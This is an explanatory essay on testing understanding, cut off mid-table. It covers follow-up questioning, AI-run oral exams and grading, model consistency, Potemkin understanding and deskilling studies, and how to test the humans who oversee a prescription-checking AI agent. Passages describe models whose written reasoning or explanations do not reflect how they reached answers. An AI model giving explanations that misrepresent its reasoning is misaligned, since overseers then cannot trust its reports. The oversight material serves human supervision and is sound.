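For example, a 78-year-old woman who weighs 55 kg and has a creatinine of 1.0 takes 0.6 mg of colchicine twice a day, and her doctor wants to add clarithromycin. Two pharmacists have correctly advised against this. The hospital asks each of them five more questions, which they can use the ward's drug reference to answer.

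| Follow-up | Strong reply | Weak reply |
|---|---|---|
| Justify the choice: why not? | Her creatinine looks normal, but her clearance is only about 40. Clarithromycin would also block the enzyme that clears colchicine. | Clarithromycin is well known for serious interactions, and with an older patient safety has to come first. |
| Change one premise: suppose a direct measurement puts her clearance at 95, and her liver is healthy. | Then the ban doesn't apply. If no other antibiotic will do, cut the colchicine to 0.3 mg once a day. | I would still refuse. The combination is dangerous. |
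| Find a planted error: a colleague's note says "Clearance 40. Halve the colchicine and give clarithromycin." | That's wrong. A lower dose is only an option if her kidneys and liver are healthy. | That seems a sensible precaution. |
| Apply the idea elsewhere: she needs midazolam while taking clarithromycin. | Be careful. The same enzyme clears midazolam, so she could stay sedated for much longer. | Be careful. Clarithromycin interacts with a lot of drugs. |
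| Say what evidence would change the original answer. | Learning that she stopped colchicine weeks ago, or a better measurement of her kidney function. | New guidelines, or a specialist's advice. |

The weak replies are fluent, and some are hard to fault. This pharmacist's lack of understanding is clearest in the replies to the changed premise and the planted error, because both have definite answers. The pharmacist gets both wrong, keeping the ban in a case where it no longer applies and dropping it in one where it still does.

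Some changes should not affect the answer. For example, the ban would still hold if the clarithromycin were for a stomach infection instead of a chest infection. Some of the colleague's notes should also be correct. Otherwise an examinee could do well by changing every answer and objecting to every note.

The examiner must also make clear which statements are hypothetical. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) describes a maths problem that gave no prices. When a question asking for the total in dollars began "Given that Jones was born in Ohio", a model replied that nobody could work out the total. When the question began by stating that Jones sold each item for $3, the model used the invented price without comment. The paper treats this as a failure to check the premise, but a sensible person might also have taken the price as a supposition. An examiner can avoid the ambiguity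 by saying "suppose" when changing a premise and by presenting a planted error as somebody's claim.

### Voice exams at New York University

Oral exams take so much staff time that universities have mostly avoided them. Ipeirotis and Rizakos had an AI voice agent conduct the final exam in a course on AI product management, for 36 students in autumn 2025 and 37 in spring 2026. The agent asked each student about decisions in their own project and then discussed a business case from the course. The exams averaged 22 minutes in the first cohort and 30 in the second.

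A Claude, a Gemini and a GPT-5 model independently scored each transcript on five criteria. Each could revise its scores after reading the others' scores and reasons. Claude then combined the results into a final grade. Grading cost about $0.29 per exam in the first cohort and $0.96 in the second, on top of a $99 monthly voice subscription. A larger course that used up the subscription would pay about $3.40 for a 30-minute exam. Two human graders would have cost roughly $21 per student.

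The agent made mistakes that a human examiner might avoid. In the first cohort, 31% of its questioning turns contained more than one question, which confused students. A program that checked each turn reduced this to 11%. The agent was also supposed to choose at random from eight business cases, but it picked the same one in six of the first seven exams. For the second cohort, ordinary code made the choice.

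Ipeirotis and Rizakos measured agreement between the graders with Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0.80 is the usual threshold for good agreement.

| | Autumn 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha before the models saw each other's scores | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| Alpha afterwards | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Scores on which all three agreed exactly, before | 29% | 49% |
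| Scores on which all three agreed exactly, afterwards | 74% | 86% |

### Why agreement is not enough

The higher alphas come from graders who had read each other's scores. If all three had adopted the average, alpha would have been 1, but we would have learned nothing more about the students. Ipeirotis and Rizakos think the models mostly responded to evidence, because they cited passages from the transcripts and the most lenient model changed its scores the most, but they can't rule out that the models were just drawn towards each other's scores. The first-round alphas are the better measure of independent agreement.

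Even graders who agree independently can share a mistake. *Explain Your Code* (Sarne, Sagi and Ben Zion, 2026) describes an exam at Bar-Ilan University in Israel that questioned 247 students about programs they had submitted. The researchers ran one AI grader, which reviewed only the code, five times on each of 49 submissions, and the scores were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.999. But on one exercise it wrongly took points off in 148 of 216 reviews because of a fault in a file the course staff had supplied.

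Adding more AI graders won't show a university whether the grades measure understanding. At NYU, the instructor and a teaching assistant graded all 36 exams from the first cohort. The instructor's marks were closest to those of the most lenient model, but the instructor accepted most of the stricter models' deductions after reading their evidence. This agreement is only weak support for the AI grades, because the instructor had seen the models' evidence first. Neither university has yet compared its AI grades with those of experts who hadn't seen them.

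There is some better evidence from teaching. The first NYU cohort averaged 1.94 out of 4 on designing experiments, a topic that had received little class time. The instructors spent more time on it with the second cohort, which averaged 2.70. Scores on a test of understanding should rise with more teaching, although the different students and the improved examining agent could also explain the increase.

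### How much one oral exam shows

The Bar-Ilan exam asked students three typed questions about their code in 16 minutes, and each answer affected how hard the next question was. Students could use AI to write the code. On the main exercise, the exam score had a correlation of 0.42 with students' average grades in the rest of their degree, while the code score had almost none. This suggests that the exam measured something about the students that the code score didn't.

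One sitting was still a rough measure, since two oral scores from the same student correlated at only 0.31. The AI examiner probably isn't the main cause, because Sarne and colleagues mention a similar correlation, 0.34, from a course in which staff gave each student two five-minute oral exams. Grading isn't either, since a grader that scored the same transcripts again gave nearly the same marks. More of the variation must come from which questions come up, how the student does that day, and which piece of work the exam covers.

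A standard formula predicts how reliable an average of several exams would be:

reliability = n × r ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here *n* is the number of exams and *r* is the correlation between two of them. With *r* at 0.31, two exams give a reliability of about 0.47, and reaching 0.80 takes nine. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because the two sittings covered different programs and a student may really have understood one better. But the low correlation is still a good reason for the hospital to ask a few questions about each of several patients instead of many questions about one.

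Human examiners also differ in how they grade. According to *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026), differences in examiners' strictness changed about one in 25 pass/fail results in a British clinical exam for physicians. In another study, 28 people marked programming work using the same written criteria, and their agreement was barely better than chance. Ipeirotis and Rizakos cite research in which shared criteria made oral exams more reliable, so criteria seem to help but don't guarantee agreement.

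### Nerves, language and hidden help

An oral exam can also measure how well someone copes with being questioned. In surveys at NYU, 83% of respondents in the first cohort and 63% in the second found the exam more stressful than a written one. Most still thought it had tested their understanding (70% and 66%). All nine respondents who had taken an oral exam before found this one more stressful, so unfamiliarity doesn't seem to explain the stress, though nine is a small sample.

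One international student said the difficulty was sometimes in "articulating my thoughts under pressure in English", not in knowing the material. People who stutter or need longer to form an answer face a similar problem. But some students with accommodations for anxiety found the AI less stressful than typical exams. Ipeirotis and Rizakos recommend adjustable time limits, an ungraded practice run and a text version, but they haven't checked whether their scores are fair to different groups. At Bar-Ilan, students typed their answers in Hebrew or English, and some had extra time. In WHYY's *Perfect homework, blank stares*, Carolyn Aslan, who trains staff at Cornell University to give oral exams, advises explaining the format beforehand and starting with easy questions.

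Follow-ups also work only if the examinee is the one answering. NYU students took the exam at home and recorded themselves on video. Rehearsed answers tend to fail after a follow-up or two, but an AI assistant feeding answers through an earpiece can answer the follow-ups too. Ipeirotis and Rizakos acknowledge that they can't fully prevent this and that the video and transcript might not reveal it. Bar-Ilan used a locked-down computer in a room with cameras, although staff watched only about five minutes of each hour of recording. If a pharmacist's answers will decide whether they may supervise the agent, the hospital should ask the questions in person.

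### Asking a model more than once

With a model, an evaluator can also repeat the same question to test its consistency. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) did this with 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four variants. The best five of 18 models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right across repeated tries and variants.

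A small error rate would explain most of that drop. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time (0.97⁴). The lower figure is therefore weak evidence that the models didn't understand the questions, but it matters to a hospital whose agent will see thousands of similar prescriptions.

Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text. A model that miscounts the mugs has probably misread the picture, not misunderstood counting. If the hospital's agent reads scanned charts, a typed copy of the same chart will help separate errors in reading from errors in understanding. The error rates are probably higher than on a typical set of easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues built each family from a question that at least one model in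 a test panel had got wrong.

### Models that can define a concept but not use it

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that follow-ups matter more for models than for people. It argues that exams work for people because people misunderstand things in only a few ways. Someone who believes a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few good questions are enough to expose the mistake.

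More formally, an interpretation of a concept is a rule that sorts every possible example into valid and invalid. Call the correct interpretation *c*. A set of questions *S* is a "keystone" set if it is just large enough that

any interpretation a person might hold that agrees with *c* on all of *S* also agrees with *c* everywhere else

A model might hold an interpretation that no person would. It could then get every question in *S* right and still be wrong about other examples. Mancoridis and colleagues call this Potemkin understanding, after the fake villages supposedly built to impress visitors.

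Researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. But after defining a concept correctly, they still failed about 40% of the time when asked to produce or edit an example of it. They were wrong about 28% of the time when judging whether something was an example. The reported failure rate for that task is 0.55 because the researchers doubled the error rate so that guessing would score 1.

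A post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that people also memorize definitions they can't apply, and that the researchers didn't give the tasks to any people for comparison. The post also halves all three failure rates, although only the last one had been doubled. The missing comparison seriously weakens the claim that no person would fail in this way. The medical student who has memorized "never give colchicine with clarithromycin" seems to fail similarly. The results are still good evidence that a correct definition from one of these models was a poor indicator of whether it could use the concept.

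The models in that study are now old, and newer ones have smaller gaps on some tasks. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) compared how well models could recognize acceptable answers and list them. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.1 was 26 points better at recognizing them, and Claude Opus 4.8 was eight points better. On tasks where the model could work through an explicit rule, switching reasoning on shrank the gaps to about one and four points, respectively. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) likewise found that better prompts or further training could close part of the gap between answering questions about what people in a story think and applying those answers.

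*A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) found that models with the relevant knowledge about a cancer case failed to turn it into a decision in about 3% to 9% of cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest gap between knowledge and decision, but although it made decisions more readily, it often chose the wrong treatment. A follow-up question should therefore ask for a decision, and the evaluator should check whether it is right, accepting "refer this to a specialist" when that is the correct answer.

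### Whether an explanation describes the reasoning

"Why?" is a natural follow-up question, but the examinee may give a good explanation that doesn't describe how they reached the answer. When a language model explains its answer afterwards, it generates new text that fits the question and the answer, and nothing in that process ensures that the text describes the computation that produced the answer.

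The reasoning a model writes before it answers may also be a rationalisation, as Nwadike and colleagues acknowledge. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports that in most of the general-purpose models tested, including GPT-5.4, the written steps were necessary for the answer less than 18% of the time. One version of Grok-4 reached 48% on medical questions. An unnecessary step can still be true, just as a pharmacist may do a sum mentally and then write it out for a colleague.

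A model can also explain the right rule and then break it. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 stated its estimates and its rule before each poker decision. In about a third of the errors, the rule was correct and the estimates were plausible, but the decision didn't follow from them. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) describes models that noticed a flaw in a falsified definition and accepted it anyway. Some of the changes to the definitions were subtle enough that people might have missed them too.

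People's explanations are unreliable for a similar reason, since people can't observe most of what leads to their own judgments. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) describes shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair on the far right. None of them mentioned position when asked for their reasons. People can also do something well but explain it badly. Sarne and colleagues cite a study in which about a third of beginners whose programs passed the tests struggled to explain their own code.

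The examiner can treat an explanation as a prediction and test it. If the pharmacist says they refused clarithromycin because of the patient's kidneys, the examiner should next ask about the same patient with healthy kidneys. If the pharmacist still refuses and can't give another good reason, the kidneys probably weren't the reason. The same test works on an agent, and the evaluator can run it several times.

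### Scoring the replies

Before it questions anyone, the hospital should write down what each reply needs to contain. In the colchicine example, the reply to the first follow-up could earn one point for the kidneys and one for the enzyme. The next three replies could each earn one point for the right decision and one for a reason that uses the relevant facts. The last could earn one point for each of two findings that would change the answer. The strong pharmacist gets all ten points. The weak one gets one point, for being careful with midazolam, although someone marking on general impression might have given far more.

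Short replies should be able to earn full marks. At Bar-Ilan, students who typed more tended to score higher, with correlations between 0.37 and 0.44. They may have written more because they knew more, but a grader could also be rewarding length. The hospital can check for this by having someone improve the wording of a few weak replies without adding content, and reduce a few strong ones to blunt fragments without removing content. If the marks change, the graders are rewarding fluency. Graders should also work from transcripts when they can, so that accent and confidence matter less.

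*PHANTOM RECALL* (2025), a study of how models handle altered puzzles, used a method that is useful for longer explanations. It split each explanation into sentences and checked separately whether each premise was true and whether the conclusion followed from it. This makes gaps in a confident explanation easier to spot. The answer key can also be wrong, as with TheoPhysEval. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam and found 16 with faulty reference answers. If an examinee disagrees with the key and gives a good argument, an expert should review the argument before anyone deducts a point.

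Good replies to varied follow-up questions are fairly strong evidence that the examinee can adapt the answer to similar cases with the help available during questioning. They are weaker evidence of who produced the original work. One Bar-Ilan student submitted code that showed strong signs of being written by AI but explained it well enough to score 92.

A single bad reply is weak evidence that the pharmacist doesn't understand, because they may have misheard the question or frozen. The examiner should ask about the same point again with a different patient. The hospital can run each follow-up on the agent several times and report both the share of all replies that were right and the share of follow-ups the agent got right every time.

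## Testing the people who supervise AI systems

An examiner who asks a pharmacist follow-up questions has already chosen the case to discuss, but a pharmacist supervising an agent on the ward has to find its wrong verdicts among many right ones. This takes at least four abilities.

| Ability | Example | Good response |
|---|---|---|
| Notice wrong output | The agent approves clarithromycin for the 78-year-old woman on colchicine because her creatinine looks normal | Reject the verdict |
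| Leave correct output alone | The agent approves azithromycin for a patient on colchicine with healthy kidneys and liver | Let it through |
| Judge when to seek help | The patient also takes an experimental drug that the ward's references don't cover | Call the team running the drug trial |
| Take over | The agent stops working halfway through the morning's prescriptions | Review the rest without it |

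A pharmacist can have some of these abilities and lack others. A pharmacist who rejects every verdict will catch every mistake, but the hospital would do as well without the agent. Another may be good at spotting the agent's mistakes but slow and unsure when starting from the chart alone.

### Why good joint results hide a weak supervisor

Suppose the agent gets 95% of prescriptions right. A pharmacist who approves everything unread will produce a joint score of 95%. A careful pharmacist who corrects four out of five mistakes, and wrongly overturns 2% of the correct verdicts, will produce

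0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.80 ≈ 97%

The two pharmacists are very different, but their joint scores are only two points apart. On a test of 200 prescriptions, each score has a margin of error of two or three points, so the hospital might not be able to tell the pharmacists apart.

Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, found something similar with 54 computer science students, who each had to program a variation on noughts and crosses as a website. The researchers randomly gave some of them a coding agent that edited their files directly. The others had a chatbot that offered only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The students with the agent produced more accurate websites in less time, but scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on questions about their own code.

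Among students with the chatbot, those who knew more about web programming beforehand made better websites. With the agent, beginners' websites were as accurate as experts', so an assessor who saw only the websites couldn't have told who knew how to program. In both groups, students who knew more beforehand still did better on the questions about the code.

The students then had to add features to their own websites with only the chatbot to help. Those who had used the agent did slightly better, apparently because they started with better code, but they did worse once the researchers adjusted for the quality of the first version. The adjusted result is harder to interpret than the unadjusted comparison because the agent had affected that quality. Someone who takes over from an AI may therefore do well for a while because the AI gave them good work to build on.

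### Fifty-two developers and an unfamiliar library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether people learn less about new software when an AI assistant helps them use it. They recruited 52 developers who used Python at least weekly but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. All had written instructions and web search. A random half also had a chat assistant, based on GPT-4o, that could see their code and write the complete solution if asked. Both groups had up to 35 minutes for two programming tasks, then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

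The developers with the assistant averaged about 50% on the quiz. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, puts the average for the others at 67% in its written summary but at about 65% on its chart. The lower figure is probably closer, because the paper reports a gap of 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz, which is 15.4% rather than the 17% stated in the paper. The reported effect size implies a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, so the true gap could be anywhere from slight to very large.

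The assistant didn't make developers significantly faster, but everyone who had it finished both tasks, while four of the 26 developers without it ran out of time on the second. The developers with the assistant had learned less, yet a manager who judged by finished work would have preferred them.

The gap was largest on debugging questions, which ask people to find and diagnose errors in code. That matters for supervision, because a supervisor's main task is finding errors. Shen and Tamkin suggest that people learned to debug by getting stuck on errors. The median developer ran into three errors without the assistant and one with it. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it, and Shen and Tamkin hadn't planned to analyse the question types separately.

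The researchers also watched recordings of how people used the assistant. Twelve developers mostly had it write or fix their code. They did this in different ways, and the average quiz score for each way was between 24% and 39%. Another twelve asked it to explain things, sometimes after it had written the code, and their averages ranged from 65% to 86%, at least as high as the average for the group without AI. However, each average covers only two to seven people, and they chose how to use the assistant, so perhaps the better programmers were more inclined to ask for explanations.

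A session of about an hour can't show how long the gap lasts. The developers with the assistant might have caught up after a week of using Trio, or fallen further behind. They were also learning something new, so the result doesn't establish that an experienced pharmacist will forget pharmacology. The quiz tested knowledge of Trio, which a supervisor of Trio code would need, but nobody had to review AI-written programs and decide which to accept.

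In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the people in the group without AI used it anyway. After stricter warnings, about a quarter still did. They then switched to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. A hospital that tests its pharmacists without AI should do so in a supervised room.

### Experiments with students

In the autumn of 2023, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues ran a mathematics experiment with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school (*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, 2024). Some students used a version of GPT-4 that worked much like ordinary ChatGPT, some used a tutor with safeguards meant to protect learning, and others had no AI. The tutor offered hints instead of solutions (Fan, *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, 2026). Compared with students who had no AI, grades on practice problems were 48% higher with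 the ordinary version and 127% higher with the tutor. When the researchers took the AI away, students who had used the ordinary version got grades 17% lower than students who had never had AI. The tutor's safeguards largely prevented this.

The way people use AI seems to matter for adults too. In one experiment in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), 585 people worked on fraction problems, about half of them with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The sidebar disappeared without warning before the last three problems. People who had used the sidebar version solved 71% of those three, compared with 77% for people who never had GPT-5. Those who said they had mostly asked it for answers solved 65%, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints or clarification. These last two groups had done about equally well on a test beforehand,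 but they weren't randomly assigned, so the people who asked for answers may have differed in some other way.

*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) reports a similar trade-off among 55 students. Those with AI scored 89% on programming tasks, against 69% for those without it, but did worse on a later quiz about the work. Immediately after the session, 48% of the students with AI could accurately recall a line of their own program, compared with 85% of those without it. Recall is different from understanding, though, and supervisors can usually look at the code again.

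Other experiments found no harm, or even a benefit. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay about it under supervision. Students who had used AI scored higher on a test taken without it, by about a quarter of a standard deviation according to Fan, and a smaller gain remained a week later. They had spent less of their time writing and more of it reading and searching for information. The gain lasted for students who used the AI as a tutor but faded for those who had it write for them.

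In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), people answered four questions about each piece of code they had studied. They averaged 3.22 right with AI and 3.23 without, but with scores this high, the quiz may have been too easy to reveal a difference. *One Click Away* describes a two-year trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools of an AI tutor set to coach pupils rather than give answers. The tutor raised mathematics scores by a modest 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year.

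These results conflict less than they seem to, because the better outcomes mostly came when people did more of the thinking themselves. Fan considers this a strong candidate explanation but not an established one, since researchers have randomly assigned the kind of assistance people get but not how they use it. Fan also argues that nobody can yet say whether AI is eroding skills across the population. The experiments are small, and the companies with data on millions of conversations don't test what their users can do without AI. The hospital can't infer from this research whether its pharmacists have got worse, so it has to test them.

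### Doctors who used AI to find polyps

Experienced supervisors might lose their skills by leaving the work to the AI. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths in the bowel. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The centres introduced software that detects possible growths during the examination, but the doctors still did some examinations without it. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of unassisted examinations in the three months before the software was introduced, and in 22.4% in the three months after. The 95% interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

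Zhou points out that the patients before and after differed in some ways, such as the proportion of women. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for this, but there may have been other differences they didn't measure. They also didn't report how long the doctors spent looking, which affects how much doctors find. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* searched for direct evidence that clinicians lose skills after using AI, and found only this study.

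A Norwegian trial has since found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without detection software, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before the software | With the software | After its removal |
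|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more while they had the software. Neither group changed significantly between the first phase and the last, after adjustment for differences between patients.

For the experienced doctors in the Norwegian study, the odds of finding a polyp in the last phase were 0.93 times the odds in the first, with a 95% interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The equivalent figure in the Polish study was 0.69, with an interval from 0.53 to 0.89. The Norwegian result is evidence against a lasting loss as large as the Polish estimate, but a smaller loss is possible. The two studies also counted different things, adenomas in Poland and larger polyps in Norway.

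Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the results may also differ because the Polish doctors were still using the software on other patients, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Any loss of skill may therefore be temporary. If so, the Polish study is more relevant to the hospital, whose pharmacists will use the agent every day and only occasionally have to manage without it. Okumura and colleagues found that doctors' unassisted detection held up over about three years of using such software, and the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls their study reassuring. But Pedersen and colleagues note that doctors may improve over three years anyway, which could hide a loss.

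### People who overrate what they know

Supervisors also need to know the limits of their own knowledge, or they won't ask for help. *Searching for Explanations* (Fisher, Goddu and Keil, 2015) reports nine experiments on whether searching online distorts people's sense of what they know. People who had searched for explanations online rated their ability to explain unrelated things higher than people who hadn't. The effect held even when the comparison group had spent the same time on the same content, and when the searches turned up nothing useful. Fisher and colleagues conclude that people mistake access to information for their own understanding.

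In *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability*, Eliseev and Marsh (2023) report four further experiments in which people who searched for explanations again rated their explanatory ability higher than people who read the same explanations without searching.

AI assistants may not always have this effect. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the developers who had the assistant correctly reported learning less than the others. Balepur's students also reported weaker understanding when they used the agent, though they still preferred it. A supervisor may therefore know they don't understand the work and approve it anyway, because checking takes effort. The hospital needs to measure how confident its pharmacists are and what they do when they are unsure.

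### A test with known mistakes

The hospital can test how well a pharmacist supervises the agent by presenting prescriptions with the agent's verdicts, some of them known to be wrong. Where possible, the wrong verdicts should come from the agent's record, because invented mistakes may be easier to spot. At least two experts should agree in advance on the correct answer for every case, including those the agent got right.

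Choosing what proportion of the test's verdicts should be wrong is difficult. At the agent's real error rate of 5%, a test of 200 prescriptions contains only ten mistakes. If a pharmacist catches eight, the margin of error on that 80% is about 25 percentage points. With 60 mistakes, the margin falls to about ten points. But a pharmacist who finds a mistake in every third or fourth prescription will probably look harder than one who hasn't found any all morning, so the test may overestimate the share of mistakes pharmacists would catch on the ward.

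One solution is to test twice. A session with 60 wrong verdicts and 140 correct ones measures how well the pharmacist tells them apart. Over the following months, the hospital can insert an occasional known mistake into routine work, at roughly the real rate, to see whether the pharmacist stays attentive. The software has to keep these mistakes from reaching patients, and the pharmacists should know that the hospital inserts them, but not when. Nobody should tell them the proportion of mistakes in either test.

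For each case, the pharmacist accepts the verdict, rejects it or asks for help, and records how confident they are. A pharmacist who is 90% confident in each of 50 decisions should be right about 45 times. If only 36 are right, the pharmacist is overconfident and will probably ask for help too rarely. The test should include some cases that require help, such as a patient taking an experimental drug, and the scoring should reward asking for it. The scoring should also penalize needless requests, or a pharmacist could do well by asking for help on every case.

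The hospital should repeat the test under three conditions.

| Condition | What the pharmacist has | What a good result supports |
|---|---|---|
| No aid | The chart and the agent's verdict | The pharmacist can suspect a problem without prompting |
| Independent sources | Also drug labels and the ward's references | The pharmacist can check the agent against evidence it didn't produce |
| AI aid | Also a second AI system that comments on the verdict | The pharmacist can review well with the aid, including when the aid is wrong |

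Each pharmacist should see different cases in each condition, and the hospital should rotate the sets between pharmacists so that an easy set doesn't favour one condition. To test whether pharmacists can take over from the agent, the hospital can remove the agent's verdicts and have each pharmacist review a short list of charts from scratch.

### Separating skill from suspicion

A pharmacist can catch more mistakes by getting better at recognizing them, or just by rejecting more verdicts. Psychologists separate the two with a measure called d-prime, written d′:

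d′ = z(share of wrong verdicts rejected) − z(share of correct verdicts rejected)

Rejecting a correct verdict is a false alarm. The function z turns a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations, so 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 20% becomes −0.84. If a reviewer rejects correct and incorrect verdicts equally often, d′ is zero, no matter how suspicious the reviewer is.

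| | Mistakes caught | False alarms | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 80% | 20% | 0.84 − (−0.84) = 1.68 |
| Reviewer B | 90% | 60% | 1.28 − 0.25 = 1.03 |

Reviewer B catches more mistakes, but Reviewer A is much better at telling correct verdicts from wrong ones. In 1,000 prescriptions with 50 mistakes, A would catch 40 and question 190 correct verdicts, while B would catch 45 and question 570. The hospital might still prefer B if a missed mistake could kill someone, but it could instead ask A to be more suspicious. If A's d′ stays at 1.68, A can catch 90% of mistakes with a false-alarm rate of about 34%, compared with B's 60%.

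The evaluator can use the confidence ratings to help check that prediction. If A accepted a verdict with little confidence, the evaluator counts it as a rejection, then sees how the two rates change.

d′ assumes that the reviewer's impressions of right and wrong verdicts follow bell curves of equal width, which may not be true. It can't be calculated for a reviewer who catches every mistake or raises no false alarms, because z is infinite at 0% and 100%, so evaluators usually add half a case to each count. It is also imprecise in small tests. With 60 wrong verdicts and 140 correct ones, the difference of 0.65 between A and B has a margin of error of about the same size, so it is only just detectable. The hospital should always look at the two rates as well as d′, since the rates determine how many mistakes get through and how much time the false alarms take.

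### When the aid makes the same mistakes as the agent

A second AI system can help a pharmacist only if it catches the agent's mistakes. If both run on the same model, the second may well misread the same charts and rely on the same false information about drugs.

Suppose the agent and the aid are each right about 95% of prescriptions. If their mistakes were independent, the aid would wrongly approve about five of every 100 mistakes the agent made. If they share most of their mistakes, the aid might approve 80 of the 100 and still be right 95% of the time overall. Knowing the aid's accuracy on ordinary prescriptions is therefore almost no help in judging how well it catches the agent's mistakes.

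An aid like this can even reduce the number of mistakes the pharmacist catches. For example, a pharmacist might catch 60 of 100 mistakes unaided. With the aid, the pharmacist might catch 19 of the 20 mistakes it flags. But the aid approves the other 80, and that reassurance might lower the pharmacist's catch rate on them from 60% to 30%, which adds only 24 for a total of 43.

The hospital can test for this by running the aid on the agent's known mistakes and counting how many it approves. A model from a different company may do better, but it could have learned from similar text, so it needs the same check. Asking the same model several times isn't a substitute, because a model can repeat the same error. The AI grader at Bar-Ilan University was very consistent and still often marked one exercise wrongly.

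Shared information causes the same problem as a shared model. If the agent and the aid both rely on a drug database with an outdated entry, they will agree on the wrong answer. The aid should work from the original chart and give its own answer before it reads the agent's explanation, which might otherwise bias it toward the agent's answer.

Drug labels and reference works are usually safer because people wrote them for another purpose, without seeing the agent's answer. They can still contain errors, and a pharmacist who has the agent summarize the label isn't using an independent source.

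### Whether a test without tools is artificial

Many supervisors would object that they never work without tools. Pharmacists, for example, have references on every ward, and a test without them may favor someone who remembers doses over someone who is good at checking them. As AI aids become a normal part of the job, testing people without those aids could seem just as artificial.

The objection is convincing for reference works. In the ABIM trial, physicians' scores were at least as informative when they could use a reference work, and a pharmacist who looks up an unfamiliar drug is doing the job properly. The condition with independent sources should therefore count most in deciding whether a pharmacist may supervise the agent. A poor score without aids shouldn't disqualify anyone who does well with the ward's references, unless the job includes emergencies that leave no time to use them.

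The case for testing people with their usual tools is weaker when those tools are AI. Accountants can rely on spreadsheets because spreadsheets very rarely get the arithmetic wrong, and any errors they make are unrelated to those of the person being audited. The hospital employs a pharmacist to review the agent because the agent is sometimes wrong in ways that another AI system may miss. Testing the pharmacist without AI shows what the pharmacist adds in those cases, even if the test doesn't resemble a normal workday.

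The AI-aided condition is still necessary because pharmacists will usually work with the aid. If a pharmacist catches 80% of mistakes with independent sources and 85% with the aid as well, without many more false alarms, the aid is worth having. If the aid lowers the figure to 65%, the hospital should change the aid or how pharmacists use it, for example by having them record their own view before they see its comment. The hospital couldn't tell that the aid had lowered the figure if it tested only one condition.

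The hospital should also repeat the test without AI periodically. The evidence on skill loss is too mixed to predict whether its pharmacists' skills will decline, and if scores fall, the hospital would have time to arrange practice before an outage.

### What EU law requires of supervisors

The European Union's AI Act has rules about the people who oversee "high-risk" AI systems. High-risk systems include those used for hiring and emergency triage, and AI in many products that need outside safety approval, such as medical devices. An agent that screens prescriptions would probably belong to the last group.

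Article 14 of the Act requires the provider to design the system so that overseers can understand what it can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output, and disregard, override or stop it. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces. Article 26 requires organizations that use the system, such as hospitals, to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority" and give them the support they need.

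These duties largely match the four abilities. But the Act doesn't define the necessary competence or set an exam or pass mark for it. A training certificate shows that a pharmacist attended a course. A record of how often the pharmacist catches the agent's mistakes, and how often they raise false alarms, would be much better evidence of competence. Authority needs separate attention, because a pharmacist who spots a mistake can't correct it if they aren't allowed to delay the prescription.

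The duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 to the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and triage, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone these dates to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

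## Comparing people and models when both have tools

When the hospital compares its pharmacists with its agent, the tools each had during testing can affect which does better.

Suppose the hospital writes 200 new questions and tests pharmacists and the agent on them, with and without the ward's drug references. It also tests pharmacists who have both the references and the agent's advice.

| | Without references | With references |
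|---|---|---|
| Pharmacists | 50% | 80% |
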